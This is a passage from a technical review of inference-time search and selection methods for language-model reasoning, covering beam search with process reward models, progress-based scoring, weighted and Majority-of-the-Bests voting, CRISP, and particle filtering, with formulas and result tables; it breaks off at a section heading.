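*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* addresses the same risk with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. It assumes one right candidate with a lead of $\Delta$ over all the others, and equal Gaussian noise. The highest score among the $n-1$ wrong candidates exceeds their mean by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to the right candidate's lead gives

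$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The paper's formula for $\hat n$ gives roughly the number of candidates at which the best wrong candidate's expected score overtakes the right one's. Beyond that number, search makes many mistakes but can still beat random selection. With a lead of one standard deviation, $\hat n$ is about 2.6, yet in the example above, selection among 16 candidates still finds the right one four times as often as chance. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that search with more than $\hat n$ candidates should be expected to do worse than no selection.

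The results are more encouraging than the paper's title. With a wider beam, the search kept more prefixes and sampled more continuations of each, so a beam width of four gave up to 16 candidates at every step. These are the accuracies with PRM scores on questions from ten subjects.

| Generator | No selection | 2 beams | 3 beams | 4 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
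| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

All three generators did best with four beams. Most of the gain came from adding the second beam, which is when selection by the PRM began. Going from two beams to four added another 0.4 to 2 points. The paper didn't test more than four beams because of the computation required. It also didn't compare the search with best-of-N at equal computation, so the results show only that PRM guidance can beat a single sample.

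When the search ranked prefixes by the generator's own probability instead, accuracy with four beams fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The paper attributes this to noise. But a purely noisy ranking would prune prefixes at random, which leaves accuracy at the level of a single sample. If the drops are real, the ranking must have tended to place wrong reasoning above correct reasoning. The standard errors at four beams were about 3 points, so the drops could also be due to chance.

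Joo and Klabjan added random errors to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of ordinary PRM-guided search by 12.7% of its original value, and tripling the noise increased the loss only to 16.9%. This fits the idea that noise alone only removes the benefit of guidance, in which case accuracy should level off near that of an unguided sample.

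### Early steps get the least reliable scores

Step-by-step search starts pruning early in a solution, when PRM scores are least predictive of whether the final answer will be correct. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a prefix's PRM score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 when the solution was nearly finished, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. The correlation was lower at most depths on problem types outside the PRM's training data.

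In the diffusion experiments, the PRM scored a state that led to a right answer above one that led to a wrong answer in 77% of pairs when hardly any tokens were hidden, but in only 54%, barely above chance, when nearly all were hidden. Pruning was also riskier at earlier stages, when more tokens were hidden. Keeping only the top candidate removed every correct lineage in 46% of cases at the earliest saved stage and in 20% at the last.

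Better scorers could improve these figures only up to a point, because an unfinished solution doesn't yet determine its own outcome. If the generator succeeds half the time from a certain prefix, even a perfect scorer can do no better than 0.5. Zhan and colleagues prove a limit for any scorer. If $I$ is the information that the unfinished solutions carry about the outcome (their mutual information, in natural-log units), and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of right and wrong outcomes, then the proportion of pairs ranked correctly is at most

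$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\pi_0\pi_1}}.$$

When right and wrong outcomes are equally common and $I$ is 0.005, no scorer can rank more than 60% of pairs correctly. In practice, getting better labels for 10,000 unfinished solutions by sampling eight fresh continuations of each raised the proportion of correctly ranked pairs by only about one percentage point.

If all the early prefixes are about equally likely to lead to a correct answer, keeping the wrong one barely lowers the chance that a single returned answer is right, but it does lower coverage, because the remaining solutions succeed or fail together more often. On a hard problem where only a few prefixes work, wrongly discarding one early also lowers accuracy, and the scorer has the least information at that stage.

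### Are the survivors the common steps?

None of these studies recorded how often the generator writes the steps that search kept or dropped. They show that search can shrink the pool and lose correct solutions, but not that it shifts the surviving reasoning toward what the generator usually writes.

One reason to expect some narrowing is that value labels favor steps from which the generator can reach a correct answer, and the search applies this preference each time it discards candidates.

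Duplicates can also help a common step fill the beam. Suppose that five of the eight first steps in the baker's problem calculate the 80 rolls in nearly the same words, while one begins with the fraction left after both sales. The PRM will probably give the five copies nearly equal scores. If those scores are the highest, two of the copies can fill both places in the beam and eliminate every other opening. The unusual opening appears only once, so even if it scores highest, it fills one place and the other goes to the runner-up.

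A search can prevent this kind of crowding by keeping at most one copy of each step. Yu and colleagues' implementation prioritized steps that weren't duplicates, so it lost coverage despite having some protection.

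## Can guided search find correct reasoning that plain sampling misses?

A search that discards prefixes can lose correct solutions, but it can also find some that the same amount of independent sampling would almost certainly miss. Whether this "expands" what the generator can do depends on whether the word means producing solutions the generator could never write or reaching, within a fixed budget, solutions it writes very rarely.

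### Impossible solutions and rare ones

Selection can't produce a solution that the generator could never generate, because every candidate comes from the generator. A solution's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so if it is zero, at least one step has a probability of zero. The generator never generates that step, so the scorer can't select it.

Exact zeros mostly come from sampling settings such as top-p, since the temperature formula gives every token some probability. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$ and drops the rest. At a top-p of 0.5, a token with a probability of 60% is the only one left. If a study restricts plain sampling in this way, another method can seem to expand the generator's abilities when it only lifts the restriction. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found this problem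 in the original evaluation of GuidedSampling, an earlier method that suggests a mathematical idea to the generator before it answers. That evaluation drew its plain samples at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. When both methods used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, plain sampling had higher coverage for 24 of 25 pairs of models.

Step-level search can reach rare solutions, and much more cheaply than best-of-N, because it can make each step of a solution more likely in turn. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the generator proposes the right step at stage $t$, after the right earlier steps. With $n$ proposals at each of $L$ stages and a perfect scorer, the search finds the solution with probability

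$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}\big[1-(1-\pi_t)^n\big] \;\le\; n^L \prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_t.$$

Guided search with $n$ candidates per step generates about as much text as $n$ complete samples. For a four-step solution and $n = 8$, the search can multiply the probability of producing it by up to 4,096, compared with at most 8 for eight complete samples.

### Four unlikely steps

Suppose a solution needs four particular steps, and the generator proposes each one with probability 0.2. A complete sample contains all four 0.16% of the time, so eight samples include a correct solution 1.3% of the time.

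Suppose a search draws eight proposals for the first step, keeps one, draws eight for the second, and so on. It generates 32 steps, as many as eight complete four-step solutions. At each step, the eight proposals include a right one 83% of the time. If the scorer always recognizes it, the search gets all four steps right 48% of the time. Independent sampling would need about 408 complete solutions to match that, or 51 times as much text.

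A real scorer will sometimes drop the right step. If it keeps a right step with probability $q$ whenever one is available, the search succeeds with probability $0.48\,q^4$, which is higher than plain sampling's 1.3% only if $q$ is above about 0.40. Choosing at random gives a $q$ of 0.24, so a scorer with a $q$ of 0.35 is clearly better than chance, but a search that uses it would still do worse than plain sampling.

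The scorer has to be much better when the right steps are common.

| Chance of proposing each right step | Eight complete samples | Eight proposals per step, perfect scorer | $q$ needed for search to win | $q$ of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 98% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.80 |

A larger budget also raises the $q$ that search needs to outperform plain sampling. If each step has a 0.2 probability of being correct, 1,000 complete samples include a correct solution 80% of the time, and a search with 1,000 proposals per step does better only if $q$ is above about 0.95. This is consistent with the crossover that Yu and colleagues found between search and repeated sampling. If $q$ were the same for all problems and budgets, guidance would help most on hard problems with small budgets, but real scorers may well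 be less reliable on hard problems.

The choice of scorer makes a large difference. Gan and colleagues ran beam search with one generator, Qwen3-1.7B, and changed only the scorer, the model that ranks the prefixes. The search kept four prefixes and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. At 12 continuations, with scorers built on Qwen3-4B, their state-propagation model beat an outcome-supervised value model by 4.9% on both MATH500 and a set of problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than either, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

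### Scoring a step by its progress

Value scores can favor paths that the generator finishes easily. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose adding a reward for how much a step changes the chance of success. Write $Q^\pi(s_t)$ for the generator's chance of reaching the right answer from the prefix $s_t$, and $Q^\mu(s_t)$ for the chance that another model, the *prover*, does so. The search ranks prefixes by

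$$Q^\pi(s_t) + \alpha\big[Q^\mu(s_t) - Q^\mu(s_{t-1})\big].$$

The bracketed term is the progress made by the latest step, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The paper calls a model that predicts this progress a process advantage verifier.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak model fails on a hard problem from nearly every prefix, so its chance of success barely changes after a step. A very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, such as restating the question. The experiments therefore usually use the generator as the prover and give it four attempts, at least one of which must succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$, the coverage formula gives the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts as $1-(1-Q)^K$. A step that raises $Q$ from 0.30 to 0.50 raises this chance from 0.76 to 0.94 for four attempts. For 32 attempts, the chance is above 0.999 both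 before and after the step, so the measured progress is almost zero.

The score can change which prefixes survive. Suppose a search has two prefixes, A and B, and can keep two of their continuations. The changes of −0.05 and +0.20 in the generator's chance of success come from Setlur and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. The prover has four attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Step | Generator's chance before | Generator's chance after | Prover's progress | Combined score |
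|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.02 | 0.71 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.18 | 0.59 |

Ranking by generator probability alone keeps A1 and A2, so every later solution starts with prefix A. Ranking by the combined score keeps A1 and B1.

If these values are exact, A2 is still more likely to succeed than B1, regardless of the earlier steps. Replacing A2 with B1 makes sense only because solutions from A1 and A2 share an opening and may fail together. The progress term helps here by keeping different openings in the search.

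Rewarding progress also favors unusual steps, in that the largest bonuses go to steps that are both rare and useful. The generator's chance of success before a step is an average over all the steps it might take next, weighted by how often it takes them. A step it takes 90% of the time already dominates that average, so it can raise the chance by at most 0.1, while a step it takes 1% of the time can raise it by up to 0.99.

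But with a best-of-$K$ prover, the bonus can't change the order of two steps from the same prefix, because both have the same "before" value and the prover's chance of success always rises with the generator's. According to the paper's appendix, the experiments computed the prover's chance from the predicted $Q^\pi$, so this holds for the learned scores too. The bonus could therefore raise one prefix above another, but it couldn't raise a rare step above a common alternative at the same point. Using a different model as the prover can reorder such steps.

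### What the progress score gained

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used them as generators. Their search sampled three continuations of each prefix it kept, and a value model chose among the finished solutions. The search was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. It also used less computation, but how much less is uncertain because the abstract reports a factor of 1.5 to 5, while the results section reports 10 for the two smaller generators and 5 for the largest.

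Part of the improvement may have come from better scoring of finished solutions. With the 9-billion-parameter generator and 128 samples, using the new score only to choose among complete solutions gained about 4% over the ORM. The search also improved, since guiding it by the combined score was 8 times as efficient as guiding it by value alone.

Search with the progress term had higher coverage than both independent sampling and search by value alone. But N in this comparison is the number of finished solutions, and the search proposes three steps for each step it keeps, so it probably used about three times as much computation as independent sampling at the same N.

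Tests of the prover support the idea that it should be neither too weak nor too strong. For the smallest generator, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. With separate models as provers, the 27-billion-parameter generator did better with the 9-billion-parameter model than with itself. (The paper's theorem about good provers concerns reinforcement learning, so the evidence for search is experimental.)

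Exploration may be only part of the explanation. The combined score also predicted the final outcome better than the learned value did, especially at early steps. An exact value would be the best possible predictor, so the progress term must have corrected some of the value model's errors. The term might help less with a more accurate value model.

Few independent studies seem to have replicated the search gains. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same formula, but as a baseline for a different reward.

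### No single best search

The idea that search suits some problems and budgets better than others predates the progress score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that how well each method worked depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. Choosing the method to suit the question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, though that figure doesn't apply to beam search alone. The paper also found that, at equal computation, a small model could outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved at a "somewhat non-trivial" rate. This fits the view that search finds reasoning the generator can already produce.

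A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best method depends heavily on the generator and the PRM, as well as on difficulty. With suitable choices, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in every case, but the best result for each type of model rose steadily with more computation.

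The design of the search also affects whether a larger budget helps. On GSM8K, *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of a tree search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, leveled off and then declined as its token budget grew. Accuracy kept improving when the search used Gumbel sampling, which draws distinct starting candidates at random according to their probabilities, and sequential halving, which divides the budget among the candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half. Neither method gives the generator new abilities, so the decline must have come at least partly from how the original search used its budget.

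Comparisons like these depend on what counts as equal computation. For example, giving each method the same number of model calls, instead of the same number of finished solutions, favors methods with long prompts. For this reason, the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Lakshmanan, You and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way of reporting computation.

### Deciding whether to start again

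A search over complete answers can avoid judging unfinished reasoning. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) do this in *Wider or Deeper?* with adaptive-branching Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a complete answer, such as a program, and tests give it a score from 0 to 1. At every node, the search can go wider by generating a new answer from the same prompt, or deeper by revising an existing answer using its test results.

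The search chooses between options by Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score that option might yield, draws one number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest number. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it gets an occasional high draw. The search can request a new answer at any node, whereas standard tree search fixes the number of branches. One version groups all the existing answers at a node into a single "continue" option. It must choose that option $d$ times in a row to reach depth $d$, so its trees tend to be wide.

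Misaki and colleagues compared adaptive branching with repeated sampling at equal numbers of model calls. On Code Contest, a set of programming problems, they used public tests to guide the search and hidden tests to score the one program it returned. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls, adaptive branching solved more problems than repeated sampling or standard tree search at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal up to 64 calls, and adaptive branching pulled ahead between 64 and 512. On three machine-learning competitions, one version of adaptive branching beat repeated sampling on all three at the largest budget of 128 calls, while the other fell slightly behind on one.

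The widening lead with DeepSeek-V3 reverses the pattern in PRM-guided search, where larger budgets helped independent sampling more. Running tests on a program is a more reliable check than scoring a partial proof, and the search can still start over after revising an answer. But the study measured how often the returned program succeeded, not coverage. A revision prompt also includes earlier answers and test results, so each call may use more compute than a fresh sample. The test results give the generator information that the question lacks, so the gain isn't purely from selection.

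*TreeRL* (2025) reports that its tree search produces more diverse and more effective responses than independent sampling with the same inference compute. The method uses these responses to train the generator rather than to choose a final answer.

### When the generator stops proposing a path

Even a perfect scorer depends on the generator to produce useful steps, and training a generator to reason can make some of those steps much rarer. Single-sample accuracy then rises while coverage over many samples falls, as Cobbe and colleagues saw when they trained a generator for too long.

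Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace much of this loss to "forks in the road" in the training data, where several next steps look reasonable and the preceding text doesn't show which to take. The data usually contains only a successful path, without the reason for choosing it, so the model learns to commit to one branch based on irrelevant cues.

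They tested this on a simple task of following links through a graph. In one version, the training solutions ran from the start to the target, so the model had to pick a branch without knowing where it led. In the other, the solutions ran backward from the target, so the model had no branches to choose between. Two small models trained on the backward solutions quickly reached near-perfect coverage and stayed there. With forward solutions, single-sample accuracy kept improving, but coverage over many samples rose and then fell. By the end of training, the model was highly confident at the forks, whether or not it chose correctly.

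Training can raise a generator's accuracy while reducing its coverage. Suppose only one of two methods solves each problem, and the generator initially picks either with equal probability. It solves 50% of problems with one sample and 99.6% with eight. After training, it picks one method 99% of the time on each problem, and that method is correct on 60% of problems. It now solves about 60% with one sample but only 63% with eight. On the other 40% of problems, eight proposals include the correct method just 8% of the time, so a step-level search would usually have no correct proposal to keep.

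How the training data varies also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on two sets of GSM8K solutions, each half in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each problem appeared in only one form, coverage over many samples eventually fell sharply, and the model increasingly used only one form for each problem. Coverage dropped only slightly when every problem appeared in both forms.

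They also found that encouraging variety in the first tokens of a solution recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining. They conclude that training had suppressed the missing paths rather than erased them. The recovered paths, at least, were still possible but had been too unlikely to appear within the budget.

### Suggesting ideas before sampling

If a useful first step is too rare, changing the prompt can make it more likely. Labiad and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model list up to ten ideas for each problem, such as a particular substitution or theorem. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then made 128 attempts, divided evenly among the ideas. Writing the list added less than 0.3% to the computation, so the comparison with 128 plain samples uses nearly the same amount of computation on each side. They also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding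 each list according to the success rate of its best idea.

The test set contained 1,000 math problems on which the larger model had failed 128 times out of 128. The model could still solve some of them. Based on 1,280 fresh samples per problem, the estimated coverage of 128 plain samples was 19.5%. For example, a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries on average has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 samples, and then a 47% chance of being solved in the next 128.

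To measure path diversity, Labiad and colleagues removed the final answers, converted each chain of thought into a numerical vector, and calculated the Vendi score. For $n$ solutions, this starts from an $n \times n$ matrix of their similarities, with each solution's similarity to itself set to 1. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix divided by $n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

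It equals 1 if all the solutions are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common, so it works as an effective number of distinct solutions.

| Source of ideas | Coverage, 128 attempts | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 19.0% | 50.4 |
| Generic advice | 22.6% | 53.5 |
| Untrained 7B model | 28.9% | 63.3 |
| Untrained 32B model | 33.8% | 62.9 |
| Trained 7B model | 39.2% | 73.0 |

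The trained model doubled coverage without any step selection. It also raised the coverage of Llama-3.3-70B, a generator it had never trained with, from 26.2% to 34.3% on the same problems.

Variety explains only part of the gain. The two untrained models produced almost equally varied reasoning, but their coverage differed by about five points. Coverage fell to 23.9% when each problem received ideas meant for a different one, so the ideas had to be relevant. The Vendi scores exaggerate the differences somewhat, because they use the similarity scale that best separated the methods.

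The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from changing the number of ideas while keeping 128 attempts. Coverage rose from 22.7% with one idea to 39.8% with ten, while single-attempt accuracy stayed between 2.15% and 2.44%. Using ten ideas spread the successes over more problems without making a typical attempt much better.

Splitting the attempts among ideas wastes most of them when most of the ideas are useless. Suppose one idea in ten gives a 2% chance of success per attempt and the others give none. If 128 attempts are split evenly, about 13 use the good idea, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%, compared with 92% if all 128 used it. A method that recognized good ideas early could therefore succeed much more often.

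The coverage figures depend on the same 32-billion-parameter language model judging whether each answer matched the known one. If it accepted even one wrong answer in 1,000, it would count 12% of unsolved problems as solved after 128 attempts. This could inflate the figures for every method, including plain sampling, and Labiad and colleagues list more robust judging as future work. Such errors don't explain the doubling as easily, unless the ideas also led to wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept.

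They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer the problems directly. It solved 16.3% of them with one attempt and 24.7% with 128. The larger model, guided by the trained list of ideas, solved 2.2% with one attempt but 39.2% with 128.

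## Which selection and search rules keep rare correct answers?

A varied pool helps only if the search and the final selection keep its correct solutions. Most alternatives to best-of-N are designed to avoid selecting wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly. But rare correct answers can resemble these errors, since both can have high scores and match few other answers in the pool. A rule that removes the errors may therefore discard rare correct answers too.

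### Weighted votes in practice

The advantage of a weighted vote over best-of-N depends heavily on the reward model. Rakhsha and colleagues used ArmoRM to score 128 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, and got 51.6% on MATH500 from best-of-N and 62.9% from a weighted vote. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter math PRM from Zhang and colleagues in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*. With 64 samples from each of four generators, their weighted vote beat best-of-N by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The vote has few errors to correct when the reward model seldom gives its top score to a wrong answer.

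The scale of the scores also matters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Rakhsha and colleagues scored solutions from Qwen2.5-3B with GRM, another ORM. The weighted vote was right only 54.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a majority vote and 77.7% for best-of-N. Negative scores could explain this. If every score is negative, each extra solution lowers the total for its answer, so the vote favors rare answers whether or not they are right.

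### Majority-of-the-Bests

The likeliest output of best-of-N is right more often than a single run of it. Majority-of-the-Bests estimates that output from one scored pool.

1. Draw $m$ of the $N$ solutions at random, with replacement.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scored solution drawn.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and return the answer recorded most often.

The generator writes nothing new, so the extra cost is negligible. The repetition isn't even necessary, because the formula for best-of-N's output distribution also applies to draws from the pool. If no scores are tied, the solution with the $k$-th lowest score wins a draw with probability

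$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

Majority-of-the-Bests is therefore a weighted vote in which each solution's weight depends only on its rank. It works with negative scores. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 77.4%.

The draw size $m$ sets the balance between frequency and score. At $m = 1$, every solution has the same weight, so the result is a majority vote. At $m = N$, the top-scored solution wins at least 63% of draws, so its answer is selected, as in best-of-N. The ORM scores from the baker's problem illustrate this change.

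| Draw size $m$ | Draws won by 20 | Draws won by 30 | Draws won by 60 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 20 |
| 2 | 25% | 51.6% | 23.4% | 30 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 30 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 60 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 34.0% | 65.6% | 60 |

With $m$ set to 2 or 3, the method rejects both the common wrong answer and the overrated rare one, and returns the right answer, 30. The weighted vote also returns 30.

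Suppose a different question produced the same pool and scores, but its right answer was 60. The reward model gave its top score to the only correct solution, so best-of-N returns it. The weighted vote and Majority-of-the-Bests with a small $m$ still return 30, which is wrong for this question. No rule based only on scores and matching answers can choose correctly in both cases, because its inputs are the same in both.

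In a larger pool, an answer needs only a modest number of high-scored solutions to win. In a hypothetical example with 128 samples and draws of $m = 11$, the reward model ranks every right solution above every wrong one. Two thirds of the wrong solutions share one answer and have scores typical of wrong solutions. A lone right solution wins only 8% of draws, while the common wrong answer wins about 61%. With six right solutions, or about 5% of the pool, the right answer wins 41% of draws and the common wrong answer about 39%, so the right answer is selected. A majority vote would need more than 50 right solutions to select it.

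Majority-of-the-Bests can also prevent the decline in accuracy that over-optimization causes. In the earlier example with 1% of wrong solutions overrated, best-of-16 was right 71% of the time and best-of-256 only 10%. With 256 samples and $m = 16$, Majority-of-the-Bests would return the right answer almost every time, because the right answer is by far the most likely output of best-of-16.

Rakhsha and colleagues choose $m$ automatically. They try $N$, three quarters of $N$, and so on, and keep the value at which the estimated distribution of answers changes least between neighboring values. Setting $m$ to $\sqrt{N}$ works about as well. These are their MATH500 results with 128 samples and $m$ chosen automatically.

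| Generator and reward model | Best-of-128 | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.7% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

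Across five problem sets, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of problem set, generator and reward model. On MATH500, it led the weighted vote by at most 2.5 points.

In a breakdown by question, the method's smaller draws lower accuracy most when the reward model is accurate but the generator rarely succeeds. These are the questions where best-of-N can select a rare correct answer. The method also loses the cases where best-of-N succeeds by luck.

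### Sampling again from the leading answers

Li and colleagues found that reward models overrated rare wrong answers. To counter this, they designed CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing), which combines a weighted vote with further sampling.

1. The generator writes a batch of complete solutions.
2. CRISP groups them by final answer and adds up the normalized scores in each group.
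3. If there is only one group, CRISP returns its answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, CRISP takes opening steps from high-scored solutions in the leading groups, and the generator writes new solutions from those openings.

The process repeats up to a maximum number of rounds. Here are the MATH results with the Skywork PRM and the compute each method used.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Time |
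|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% | 11,550 | 59 s |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71% | 57% | 18,014 | 211 s |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% | 27,012 | 269 s |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% | 11,535 | 91 s |

CRISP generated about as much text as best-of-N but took longer, since each round can start only after the previous one finishes. On the easier GSM8K problems, it used 3,499 tokens compared with 6,340 for best-of-N, presumably because it often stopped early.

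Most of this gain probably comes from sampling again rather than from adding up scores by answer, since an ordinary weighted vote with the same PRM scored 60% and 62%, no better than best-of-N. CRISP also needs a good scorer. With the Skywork ORM and Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 49% on MATH, while a weighted vote scored 53% and a majority vote 57%.

CRISP favors leading answers more strongly than the other rules for the final choice. It takes the openings for the next round from groups of solutions with high totals, which can produce more solutions with the same answers and raise those totals again. A right answer that appeared only once in the first batch may supply no openings. If every solution in the first batch gives the same wrong answer, CRISP stops without drawing more samples that might correct it.

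### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-N leaves the scores alone and makes the choice random. It returns solution $i$ with a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the pick is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. In a large pool, the probability of returning a given solution is roughly proportional to the generator's probability of writing it times $e^{\lambda r}$. Unlike in best-of-N, extra samples therefore don't keep making the selection stronger.

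Suppose 10% of samples are correct and score 0.9, 0.9% are overrated errors that score 1.0, and the rest are ordinary errors that score 0.2. As the pool grows, best-of-N's accuracy approaches zero, while soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 10$ levels off at about 80%. With $\lambda = 3$, soft best-of-N levels off at 45% because it still often selects ordinary errors, and with $\lambda = 30$ it levels off at 36% because it often selects overrated ones.

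The same restraint makes soft best-of-N less likely to return very rare right answers. If only one sample in a thousand is right, with a score of 0.9, and the others score 0.2, best-of-N returns the right one whenever it is in the pool. In a large pool, soft best-of-N returns it about 52% of the time with $\lambda = 10$ and less than 1% of the time with $\lambda = 3$. A low $\lambda$ mostly preserves the generator's mix of answers, including its common errors.

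### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar solutions

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of solutions that look unfamiliar. Their method, *caution*, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a solution, using ordinary samples from the generator. The predictions should be accurate for solutions like those samples and poor for others. The adjusted score subtracts the squared prediction error:

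$$r_{\text{caution}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2,$$

where $T(y)$ is the reward model's representation and $P(y)$ the network's prediction. The method then returns the solution with the highest adjusted score. Training the network needs questions but no correctness labels, and scoring a solution costs roughly as much again as running the reward model.

They tested it on solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using OASST, a small reward model that Huang and colleagues also found prone to over-optimization. The network was trained only on GSM8K questions. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 samples.

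| Score used for the choice | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy fell by 7.7 points from its peak as the pool grew, while caution's accuracy fell by only 1.5. But choosing the most familiar solution, without scoring correctness, did almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding odd solutions rather than from judging the remaining ones better.

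Some of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example of a successful penalty, the penalized solution was wrong and wordy, but it also ignored the required answer format. The 3-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 accuracies are also strangely low, given that Puri and colleagues report 26.8% for a single attempt by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. If many of the larger model's answers failed because a program couldn't read them, a penalty on unfamiliar formats would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

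The penalty applies to unusual solutions whether they are correct or wrong, and it can be severe. On GSM8K, caution did best with 80% of the weight on unfamiliarity and 20% on the reward score, after both were scaled to the same spread. With those weights, a correct solution that is one standard deviation less familiar than a wrong one needs a reward score more than four standard deviations higher to beat it.

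However, a rare answer can come from a solution that looks familiar. In the baker's problem, the correct solution uses the same kind of sentences and arithmetic as the common wrong one, so caution should penalize it little, even if it appears only once. Unlike voting, which penalizes uncommon final answers, caution penalizes unusual writing and reasoning. The main results don't separate unusual correct solutions from unusual errors, so it's unclear how often caution rejects correct ones.

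### Resampling partial solutions

*Particle filtering*, which Puri and colleagues adapted from statistics, replaces beam search's strict cutoff with a random draw. Each partial solution is a *particle*.

1. The generator extends each of the $N$ particles by one step.
2. The PRM scores them.
3. The search draws $N$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w_i}$, where $w_i$ is a particle's score.
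4. The generator extends the drawn particles, and the process repeats until every solution is finished.

A high-scored particle usually gets several copies, but a low-scored one still has some chance of surviving. Step 3 applies the soft best-of-N rule to prefixes. If the system reuses stored computation for shared prefixes, generation takes about as much compute as writing $N$ complete solutions, though the PRM has to score every step.

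With a budget of 64 samples and the same PRM throughout, particle filtering had the highest MATH500 accuracy for all four generators.

| Generator | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote | Diverse verifier tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
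| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

These gains are larger than in most earlier search studies. In the diffusion experiments of Zhan and colleagues, for example, resampling restored most of the coverage but hardly any accuracy. The PRM may account for much of the difference, since it did best when Puri and colleagues compared it with others on 100 of the problems.

### How the particles collapse

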